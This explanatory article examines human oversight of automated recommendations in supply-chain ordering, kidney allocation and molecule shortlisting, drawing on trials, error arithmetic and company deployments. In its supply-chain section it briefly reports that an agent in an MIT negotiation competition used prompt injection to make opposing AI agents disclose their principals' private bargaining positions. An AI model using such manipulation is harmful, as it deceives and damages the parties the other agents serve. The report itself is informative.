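# Human oversight of AI in supply-chain, organ-allocation and drug-discovery decisions

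## What does human oversight of an automated recommendation consist of?

Human oversight of software is the work people do to check what a program proposes or does, and to change or stop it when something is wrong. Researchers had studied it for decades in aviation, nuclear power and factories before people commonly demanded it for artificial intelligence. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when a risk calls for it. They judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In supply chains, organ transplantation and drug discovery, people often have to check a recommendation about a single order, organ or batch of molecules.

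For a retailer's warehouse, a planning program might forecast sales until the next delivery, subtract the stock on hand, add a margin for error and propose an order of 400 cartons. A planner can then send the order, change its size or cancel it.

When a donor's kidney becomes available in the United Kingdom, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ offering, uses a program to exclude patients who could not receive it and rank the rest. Clinicians at the top-ranked patient's transplant centre then accept or decline the offer. If they decline, it moves to the next patient. About 8,000 organs a year go through such schemes, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms*, a public record of the software.

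Suppose a drug company's model scores 100,000 possible molecules on how strongly each should bind to a protein involved in a disease and how likely each is to be toxic. The chemists can afford to make only fifty, so the model lists its best fifty. The chemists strike some out, add others and send the list to the laboratory.

An **automated recommendation** is a ranking, score, quantity or proposed action that software produces for a decision affecting people or resources. The 400 cartons, the patient at the top of the ranking and the fifty molecules are all examples. The software need not learn from data. The British organ ranking, for instance, comes from a program that applies written rules worked out by clinicians, statisticians and patients. An **override** is a person's decision to depart from the recommendation. The planner who orders 250 cartons instead of 400 overrides the program,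 and so does the chemist who strikes out a molecule. Clinicians have a narrower power to override, because they can decline a kidney for one named patient but cannot choose another patient to receive it.

### Approving, watching and changing the rules

Each of these examples has a **human in the loop**, meaning that no recommendation takes effect until a person approves or changes it. The retailer could instead let the program send its orders every midnight while the planner watches a screen and occasionally cancels one. The planner would then be a **human on the loop**, who can intervene in a system that acts by itself.

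Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. A well-known scale of automation puts "the computer acts if the human approves" only one step below "the human has a limited time to veto", but Baum and Laux argue that the human role changes in kind between those steps. When the planner is ill or busy, no orders go out under an approval rule, but all of them do under a veto rule.

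People use the two labels loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to separate traditions in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, where the human may be preventing accidents, authorising an attack or supplying training data. A supply-chain case involving several AI agents shows how the confusion matters. An **AI agent** is a system, usually built on a large language model (the technology behind chatbots), that carries out a task over many steps and can use other software.

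*From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* (Saravanan Venkatachalam and Arunachalam Narayanan, Supply Chain Management Review, 2026) describes a case in which, five days into a month, one agent detected that orders and till sales in a manufacturer's East region were running more than 5 percent above plan. It triggered a second agent, which raised the regional forecast. A third projected that the region's warehouse would run out of stock within 14 days and that the service level, roughly the share of demand the company meets on time, would fall from 96 percent to just over 80. A fourth compared remedies and recommended moving 1,000 units from a central warehouse. Planners then received an alert and kept the power to approve the transfer.

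The article's title describes these planners as on the loop, but a person's control has to be assessed separately for each step. By Baum and Laux's test, the planners are in the loop for the transfer, which needs their approval, and at most on the loop for the new forecast, which does not. The system also alerts them only when it finds a target at risk, so a shortage that the monitoring agent missed would never reach them for approval.

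The oversight described so far is **case review**, in which a person checks one recommendation at a time. In **rule review**, people examine the formula or model that produces the recommendations, and its results across groups. The British organ schemes use both. Clinicians judge each offer, while statisticians and advisory groups review a new scheme every three months at first and in full at five years, and change it if it disadvantages a group of patients. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's AI-written report, from systemic oversight, such as a designer tracking a model's accuracy over many cases and retraining it.

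Reviewing the rules can reveal faults that no single case shows, such as unfairness between groups, but it usually comes too late for the person whose case went wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this position "over the loop" and notes the same weakness, but also warns that approving each case turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. People can also set limits before the system runs, such as the most a purchasing agent may spend without approval. Baum and Laux treat such limits as a distinct form of control that can still work when a system acts too fast for anyone to follow.

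When people cannot review every case, the system may pass some to them instead of recommending an action, which is called **deferral**. For example, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says that welfare software should alert an official and hand over the case when income records conflict with the income a claimant declared. But the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) also warns that software can register high uncertainty and still continue unless its designers have built in a handover.

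### What a reviewer needs

A planner who clicks "approve" 300 times a morning without reading is in the loop and oversees nothing. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that separate an effective overseer from a signature:

- *Causal power*: the person can make a difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
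- *Self-control*: the person can choose an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a numbingly dull task may prevent.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk.

They argue that the first three together make someone morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is a responsible person with the right aims. By the same argument, an organisation that names a reviewer but withholds the power or the knowledge has someone to blame but has not reduced the risk. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment with a simulated drone crash in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than participants who had one.

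In practice, these conditions require, among other things, that a planner, clinician or chemist have the power to change the outcome before it takes effect. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, asks whether the human has real influence at that point, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter the decision. Sterz and colleagues would not count "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that nobody reads.

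Reviewers also need either information that the system lacks or a way to check its reasoning. A planner may know that a large customer is about to close, and a transplant clinician may have seen the patient that morning. But if all that chemists know about the toxicity of a molecule nobody has made is the model's score, they can agree or disagree but have nothing to check the score against. Confidence figures, the input data and results from similar compounds would help them check it. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) sets a stricter standard for research, requiring that scientists be able to understand how a model's behaviour unfolds, by the standards of their own discipline.

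The order in which reviewers see information also affects their judgment. If they see a score first, they can anchor on it and pay more attention to evidence that agrees with it. This is one cause of **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues mention a possible remedy, showing the recommendation only after the reviewer has reached a view.

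How much time a review needs depends on the judgement involved. In the EDPS's example, checking that a photograph shows a person driving takes a moment, while deciding whether the driver is breaking the law takes longer. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests setting a maximum workload per shift and giving reviewers no other duties during review. It also proposes periodically testing reviewers' competence on decisions they make without the software. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because they think it works through the other conditions, since a skilled reviewer is more likely to notice the problem and use the available powers well.

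The last requirement, freedom from punishment for disagreeing, is easy to overlook because it rarely appears in the software. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, each with a different level of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the result, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. It also reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

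Well-meant accountability measures can also discourage reviewers from correcting bad outputs. Sterz and colleagues expect that reviewers who must justify themselves will pay closer attention, but that some will let a bad output stand if changing it means filing a report. Under the EDPS checklist, organisations should log every override and also let operators halt a whole system without reprisal. These measures are compatible only if logging does not penalise disagreement. If planners must give reasons for changing an order but not for accepting it, they have an incentive to accept it.

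### Control by people who never see the case

Sterz and colleagues ask what one overseer needs. In an older philosophical account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the whole arrangement of people and machines. They wrote mainly about weapons, where campaigners and governments were demanding "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, and propose two necessary conditions for such control.

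The first, *tracking*, requires that the system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would change to match if either were different. Good results alone do not prove this. One image program reliably told wolves from huskies, but only because the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. A model that favoured molecules because they resembled those its developers had tested most often would have the same defect.

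The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them answerable for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a failure in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same failure could occur if a software supplier knows where its forecasts become unreliable but the purchasing manager using them does not.

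On this account, designers, lawmakers or managers can have control even if they never see an individual case. This fits organ offering well, because a clinician deciding on one kidney cannot change the weight the formula gives to waiting time, but the people who design and review the scheme can. Responsibility for the ranking therefore traces to them, and responsibility for accepting the kidney traces to the clinician.

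Tracking leaves open the hard question of whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system may be under meaningful control and still serve bad ends. Later work distinguishes between near and distant reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can follow the immediate instruction perfectly and still fail the purpose behind it. For example, a purchasing agent told to prevent shortages might do so by filling a warehouse with food that will spoil.

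### Five ways in which decisions differ

The same reviewer, with the same powers, can achieve more with some decisions than with others. The most obvious reason is time. Gaube and colleagues note that an overseer can do less when failure soon follows the first warning sign. It also matters whether the decision can be reversed, because a mistake in an order that can be cancelled is correctable afterwards in a way that a kidney transplant is not.

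A third difference is how soon an error shows. Reviewers can adjust if they learn within a week that they were wrong, but not if they learn after five years or never. Some errors stay hidden because of the decision itself, since nobody observes how a patient would have done with a kidney that the clinicians declined, or how a discarded molecule would have performed in the laboratory.

Decisions also differ in whether a correct answer exists. Next month's sales and whether a molecule binds to its target can both be measured, but no measurement can determine how much weight organ allocation should give to a long wait relative to a better chance of survival. A reviewer can catch errors in the first kind of decision, but in the second can only apply different values, which may be harder to challenge than the formula's.

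Finally, the harm from a mistake may fall on someone other than the reviewer's employer. The EDPS cites field experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, in which staff tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Staff have more reason to look for mistakes that cost their company money than for mistakes that harm a patient or an applicant, so the reviewer's intentions matter more in the second case.

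The table applies these features to the opening examples. Other decisions in the same fields can be quite different. For example, giving a new drug to a person for the first time is much harder to undo than putting a molecule on a list.

| | Reorder quantity | Kidney offer | Molecule shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Hours to weeks | Short, because the organ deteriorates | Days to weeks |
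| Can people undo it? | Often, at a cost, until the goods ship | Not after the transplant | Yes, by revising the list |
| When does an error show? | Days to months | Days to years; after a refusal, perhaps never | Weeks to months; for a discarded molecule, perhaps never |
| Correct answer or choice of values? | Mostly a forecast, plus a trade-off between cost and shortages | A medical forecast and a choice about fairness | Mostly a question of fact that tests can answer |
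| Who bears the harm? | The company, its customers and suppliers | The patient, and others waiting | The company at first; later, perhaps, trial participants and patients |

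## Does adding a human reviewer improve decisions?

Suppose a system errs in a share *e* of its cases. A reviewer who checks every case corrects a share *d* of those errors but also spoils a share *f* of the correct answers by overriding them. The share of wrong decisions after review is then

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term counts the errors the reviewer missed, and the second counts the errors the reviewer introduced. The table shows results for a reviewer who catches half of all errors (*d* = 50%) and changes one correct answer in 25 to a wrong one (*f* = 4%).

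| System's error rate | Errors caught per 1,000 cases | Correct answers spoiled per 1,000 cases | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 32 | 13.2% |
| 10% | 50 | 36 | 8.6% |
| 5% | 25 | 38 | 6.3% |
| 1% | 5 | 40 | 4.5% |

A reviewer who reduces errors in a poor system can add errors to a good one, even when working equally well on both. Review lowers the error rate only while the system's own error rate, *e*, is above *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is 7.4 percent for this reviewer. A better system therefore needs a reviewer who is more selective about which answers to change. If the system is wrong in 1 percent of cases, a reviewer who catches half of the errors must change fewer than about one in 200 correct answers to wrong ones for review to lower the error rate.

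In practice, *d* and *f* will probably change as the system improves. Reviewers who rarely see errors may stop looking for them, which lowers *d*, and may also override less often, which lowers *f*. If a reviewer approves everything, *d* and *f* are both zero, and the organization pays a salary without changing the error rate.

The formula gives all errors equal weight. At a 5 percent error rate, the reviewer in the table catches 25 errors and introduces 38, so review still reduces total harm if the caught errors are, on average, more than about one and a half times as harmful as the new ones. A planner who stops an order for 40,000 cartons that should have been 400 can prevent more harm than many small misjudgements cause. The formula also requires a correct answer to exist, and it leaves out legitimacy and accountability. A patient may reasonably want a doctor to consider their case and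 answer for the decision, even if the doctor's involvement does not change the odds of a good outcome.

### Reviewers and algorithms in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95 percent of the combined systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are directly relevant to case review. The paper reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. The combination did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone by 0.23.

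A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors software needs to know how doctors with the software compare with doctors alone. An organisation that already has the software and is deciding whether a person must approve its output needs to know how the two together compare with the software alone. The answer depends on whether people or the AI are better at the task. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46, but where the AI alone was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54.

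In one set of experiments in the analysis, the AI was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks. People sorting photographs of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI. Because *e* was 27 percent in both tasks, the difference between the two combined results came entirely from *d* and *f*. The people looking at birds must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. If the people reading hotel reviews corrected half of the AI's errors, they must also have spoiled about a quarter of its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

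Most of this evidence comes from researchers' own test platforms, and the results vary widely between experiments. The analysis also leaves out tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone. Someone reviewing a bird photograph has none of the private information that a supply-chain planner may have. In at least one inventory experiment, human review improved results.

Newer evidence shows the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor to the 2024 analysis, puts the advantage of human-AI combinations over people alone at 0.53 across 1,955 measured effects. Only 171 of those effects came with a measurement of the AI alone, and in these the combination trailed the better of the person or the AI by 0.35. Most researchers still test whether AI improves people's decisions without testing whether people improve the AI's.

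The largest medical trials also lack a test of AI alone. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 under standard double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44 percent. This is strong evidence for giving radiologists the software. But both arms of the trial included radiologists, so it cannot show what they added to the software. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* does report results for AI alone, which found 89 percent of fractures on CT scans. Doctors with AI found 88 percent and doctors without it 83 percent, though only three studies had tested doctors with AI.

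*Evolving AI Integration in Complex Medical Decision-Making and Multidisciplinary Transplant Care* (Dzieran et al., 2026) is more optimistic. It concludes from trials and multicentre studies that doctors and AI together achieve better outcomes than either alone, and it favours weighing the two judgements together over making the doctor accept or reject the AI's answer. The bird experiment shows that such gains are possible, but the pooled results give no reason to expect them by default, especially where the software already performs better than the person.

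### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias lowers *d* because the reviewer lets errors through. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this effect with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those given sound recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

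No group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none. The AI was also wrong unusually often, in every second case. Doctors who see that many errors have more reason to become suspicious than doctors who see one a month, so the bias could be stronger in ordinary work.

An AI's errors do less total damage when they are rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists worked both with and without an AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. After AI assistance, accuracy improved more often than it fell. It fell in 32 readings, 12 of which met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the model's error.

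Wrong advice is persuasive partly because of the evidence that comes with it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions, then showed them an AI's answer with citations and let them revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. When the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, doctors who thought no citation supported the AI's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one citation supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may have been harder. Still, a conscientious reviewer would check the sources, and the doctors who found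 them convincing often gave up correct answers.

Reviewers might learn to resist bad advice if they found out how their decisions turned out. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which re-examines the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, argues that research on human-AI collaboration has neglected this kind of learning. But feedback can fail. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 doctors to treat 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. The labels were meaningless, because 70 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients recovered in both groups. The doctors learned each patient's outcome immediately.

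Participants gave the drug to 89 percent of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56 percent of the others, although the label was false. They later rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both. Because they treated the second group less often, they saw fewer recoveries in it, which made the label seem accurate. Reviewers who decline a kidney or discard a molecule may get no feedback on whether they were right.

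### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of trusting the model too little, which raises *f*. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named this mistake and studied it in experiments where participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had watched the model forecast and err were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. People lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human forecaster who made similar mistakes.

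This tendency is especially a problem for oversight because a reviewer's job is to look for the system's errors. A planner who remembers the week when the program ordered far too much ice cream may reduce its orders for years, even when they are correct.

Doctors also leave good advice unused. In Chanda and colleagues' study, they did not adopt the AI's correct answer in 61 of the 171 cases where their own first answer was wrong. The study reports the AI's accuracy by citation support for 192 questions, and we can infer from those figures that the AI alone was right on about 87.5 percent of them. Doctors with its help were right on 82.6 percent of the full set. The gap was wider in a randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis cited by Sánchez, where doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent, barely above the 74 percent for doctors without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent. Aversion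 to AI advice may not fully explain this, because some of those doctors may have asked the model poor questions.

Telling reviewers to be more sceptical, or more trusting, is a poor remedy because a single group can show both failures at once, and more scepticism raises *d* and *f* together. An improvement has to help reviewers tell good recommendations from bad ones.

### Attempts to make review work better

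Having reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the AI's takes little effort and may help against anchoring, but the evidence does not support relying on it. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial that compared the two orders, using a version of ChatGPT customised for collaboration. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 points higher than those with conventional resources, and clinicians who used it as a second opinion scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant and, if anything, favoured seeing the AI first. The second group may have been better at resisting wrong advice, which average scores could hide. However, Chanda and colleagues' doctors all answered first and still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI contradicted it with a wrong one.

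Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had more success with a warning signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not separate the effects of the two cues. The traffic light depends on the three models detecting errors, so it would give false reassurance if they all made the same mistake.

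Explanations have a mixed record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference on average. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment with 101 American radiologists that helps explain this. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. A list gives readers little to check, unlike a chain of reasoning, which they can examine for a faulty step.

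Organisations can also give the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis did this, and their combined result was positive, at 0.22, but far too uncertain to show whether the approach helps. Another option is to send reviewers only the cases the system is likely to get wrong, which raises *e* among the cases they see and so makes the arithmetic more favourable.

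### Do reviewers keep their skill?

A reviewer who relies on a system every day may gradually lose the ability to notice what it misses. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI tools mark possible growths on the video image. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

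This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex, but Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the patients probably also differed in other ways. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

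Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after using an AI tool. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had the tool and 27.2 percent after it was removed, a difference that was not significant. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while they had the tool and showed no significant gain or loss after it was removed. The measure excludes smaller polyps, and several of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

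The two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using the tool. That would be less reassuring for oversight than for the doctors, because reviewers by definition still work with the system.

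### Can a review requirement do harm?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that requiring human review can be worse than not requiring it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. Because the policies assume that they can, the promise of human review makes it acceptable for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms that might otherwise have met resistance. The agency and its supplier gain a false sense of security and can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

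Green would replace reliance on human reviewers with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human review it proposes works. The public would then have a say before the agency started using the algorithm.

A defender of review requirements can accept most of Green's evidence and still object. Poor average results are weak evidence against a reviewer who is better than the system at the task or has information it lacks. A reviewer who can stop a decision also protects against faults that nobody foresaw when approving the system, such as a corrupted record. Someone wrongly refused a benefit needs help this week and can't wait for a public inquiry into the algorithm, which may take a year. Without the requirement, agencies could run the same bad algorithms with nobody checking, unless something else stopped them.

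Green's proposal allows human review where reviewers demonstrably help, so the remaining dispute is mostly about who has to prove what. The experiments favour Green on this point, because trained doctors missed planted errors and experienced ones gave up correct answers. The presence of a qualified person is therefore weak evidence that review works. An organisation could get better evidence by adding unannounced cases with known answers to the reviewers' queue, some with a wrong recommendation and some with a right one, and counting how many of each they change.

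## Which supply-chain decisions does software now make, and what can go wrong?

A supply chain is the sequence of firms, warehouses and vehicles that gets a product from its raw materials to the customer. Software can now make recommendations at every stage, and how much a person still does depends on the decision.

| Decision | What the software produces | Who normally acts on it |
|---|---|---|
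| Demand forecast | Expected sales of each product in each place and period | Other software, which turns the forecast into orders; planners may adjust it first |
| Reorder quantity | The number of units to order now | A planner, or the software itself for routine products |
| Supplier choice and negotiation | A ranking or risk score; offers and counter-offers | A buyer, though some large firms let an AI agent agree the terms |
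| Routing and stock placement | Delivery routes; transfers between warehouses and shops | Drivers and warehouse staff, who carry out the plan |
| Response to a disruption | Possible remedies with their estimated costs | A planner or manager, who chooses one |

### How software calculates an order

The standard reorder method is much older than AI. The software sets a target stock level and orders the difference between that target and what the company already has or has already ordered:

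order = target stock level − (stock on hand + stock on the way)

Suppose a retailer expects to sell 400 cartons a week, orders once a week and waits two weeks for delivery. Today's order arrives in two weeks and the next one a week later, so the stock on hand and on order, including today's order, must last three weeks. That takes 1,200 cartons, and the retailer adds 200 as a margin for error, called safety stock, for a target of 1,400. The software subtracts the 600 cartons in the warehouse and the 400 already on the way, then orders the remaining 400. If the result is negative, it orders nothing.

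An error in any of these numbers changes the order or its effect. If someone counts 700 cartons when there are 600, the software orders 100 too few. If delivery takes three weeks instead of two, the retailer needs another 400 cartons but has only 200 in safety stock. The size of the safety stock also depends on how bad the company thinks it is to run out, which it can't determine from sales records.

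AI can improve the target without changing the rest of the method. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer where some of the researchers work. A neural network sets the target from 190 inputs, including recent sales, coming promotions and delivery times, and the software then subtracts existing stock as above. The developers trained the network by replaying 90 days of history for 50,000 products and scoring its orders on how often products ran out and how long stock sat unsold. Reducing the share of days out of stock by one percentage point counted about as much as reducing storage time by two days.

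The old method was a useful safeguard. The developers also trained a network without the subtraction or a second rule, which ties the target to past and forecast sales. In a test on later data, the share of days on which products ran out was 10 percentage points higher with this network than with the one that used both rules.

### What companies have deployed

Companies and their suppliers describe planned systems in similar language to running ones. Under the useful standard in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), evidence of a real deployment should document what the software controlled, how it reached production, what safeguards it had and how its effects were measured.

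Alibaba comes closest to meeting this standard. Since October 2025 its system has set orders for all of the more than one million product-warehouse combinations that the company manages on its Tmall site. In a pilot in July 2024, stock of the chosen products sat for 9.5 days less, relative to the change in other products, and ran out slightly less often. But Alibaba had chosen products with serious inventory problems, some of which would probably have improved anyway. The estimated gains were smaller in the wider rollout in April 2025. Compared with a simulation of the older software, stock sat for one day less for imported products and two days less for domestic ones, with no clear difference in shortages. Neither comparison tested the system against human planners.

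Amazon says it forecasts demand for more than 400 million products a day and uses the forecasts to decide what to stock, how much and in which warehouse. Checking one day's forecasts at one second each would take a person more than twelve years, so people can realistically review only the model and a small selection of its results. Errors in the overall forecast matter a great deal at this scale because a change of a few percentage points is equivalent to several warehouses full of products, according to a company vice president interviewed by Amazon Science, its research site.

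The delivery company DoorDash runs DashMart, a network of small warehouses for groceries and convenience goods. PYMNTS's *DoorDash Hands 90% of DashMart Purchasing to AI* (2026) reports that software from Atomic, a Boston start-up, handles 90 percent of DashMart's purchasing and that employees deal with the exceptions it flags. This is deferral, which protects the company only against errors that the software detects as unusual. The 90 percent figure measures how much of the buying is automated, not its quality. DoorDash had used another company's forecasting and replenishment software since 2022, according to Retail TouchPoints' *DoorDash Deploys Supply Chain Solutions to Support Scaling of First-Party Fulfillment* (2025), so it was not switching from manual ordering.

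Walmart gives software more autonomy over routine problems than unusual ones. Walmart (2025) says that its Self-Healing Inventory system automatically redirects surplus stock to the shops that need it and has saved more than $55 million, but does not explain how it calculated the saving. CFO Dive (2026) reports that for a sudden event such as a fire, the software proposes actions and employees carry them out, as described by Indira Uppuluri, who runs the company's supply-chain technology.

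Some companies also let AI agents negotiate. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone use them to strike supplier deals with binding terms, which raises the question of who is liable for a bad deal. The article also describes a competition led by MIT researchers, with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which warm, polite agents generally did better than ruthless ones. But one successful agent got its opponents to reveal their private bargaining positions through prompt injection, which means sending text designed to make the other model follow the sender's instructions. If an agent revealed the most its buyer would pay, the buyer might not notice, because the contract could look ordinary and the price only slightly worse.

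### Why many agents only advise

Vendors promise more than this. The software company SAP advertises that AI agents move AI "from suggestion to execution", and *Supply chain agents replace apps as Blue Yonder rethinks work* (Wilson, 2026) describes another vendor's move from dashboards to supervised agents. *Retailers bet on AI for supply chain, ‘smart’ shopping* (Gross, 2026) reports that chains including Gap and Kohl's described their use of AI on their latest investor calls, and that retailers planned to speed up adoption in late 2026.

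Results have been slower to arrive. The consultancy BCG (2026) found that most supply-chain deployments still assisted staff or automated narrow tasks, and that only 30 percent of companies reported measurable value from AI. BCG expects agents to transform the field soon, so it has little reason to understate their progress. *Supply Chain Management Review's AI Agents*, a collection of the trade journal's articles, includes a February 2026 article on how to recover after early pilots of AI agents underperformed.

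One reason is probably the lack of feedback. The survey of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that Alibaba used, finds that companies usually deploy it in one narrow part of an existing system, and more often where decisions repeat and results come back quickly. Reordering suits this kind of training well because a retailer makes thousands of similar decisions a week and soon sees which products ran out. A port closure may happen only once in several years, so a company has little evidence to justify letting an agent act alone.

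Acting also requires more access than advising. An agent only needs to read shipping schedules and stock records to recommend a different port, but to make the change it must be able to cancel one booking, pay for another and alter orders in systems that may belong to other firms. A bad booking may lose the company a shipment, whereas a bad recommendation wastes a few minutes of a planner's time. Keeping the agent advisory is therefore sensible, although it gives up most of the time savings the vendor promised.

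### When the count or the forecast is wrong

Starbucks tried to automate both the ordering and the counting of its stock, but later cut back automated ordering and abandoned automated counting. *Inside Starbucks' supply struggles*, a January 2026 Reuters investigation by Cunningham, describes an "automated ordering" program that used machine learning to predict each café's sales. Employees said it tended to order too little. In late summer 2024 the company tested larger shipments, but it dropped the test about eight weeks later, after a change of chief executive.

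In 2025 Starbucks scaled back automated ordering shortly before its autumn promotion and gave café staff more control. Cafés across the United States then received too many bacon sandwiches, apple croissants and other seasonal foods. One barista in Connecticut threw away three rubbish bags of food in a night, and a New York food bank confirmed that Starbucks' donations of unsold food rose that September. Because the promotion and the ordering change came at almost the same time, it is unclear which caused the surplus, but the episode shows that returning decisions from software to people does not by itself improve orders.

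That same September the company introduced an app that counted syrups, milks and other drink supplies from camera and laser scans of the shelves. Its maker advertised 99 percent accuracy, but ten café workers and managers told Reuters that it often confused similar milks or missed items. A shift supervisor told Rogelberg (2026, *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*) that when the app overcounted a product, the café received too little of it. The miscounted warehouse in the example above had the same problem. Starbucks said that the app had improved availability, but not by how much. Cunningham reported in May 2026 that the company had retired it after nine months.

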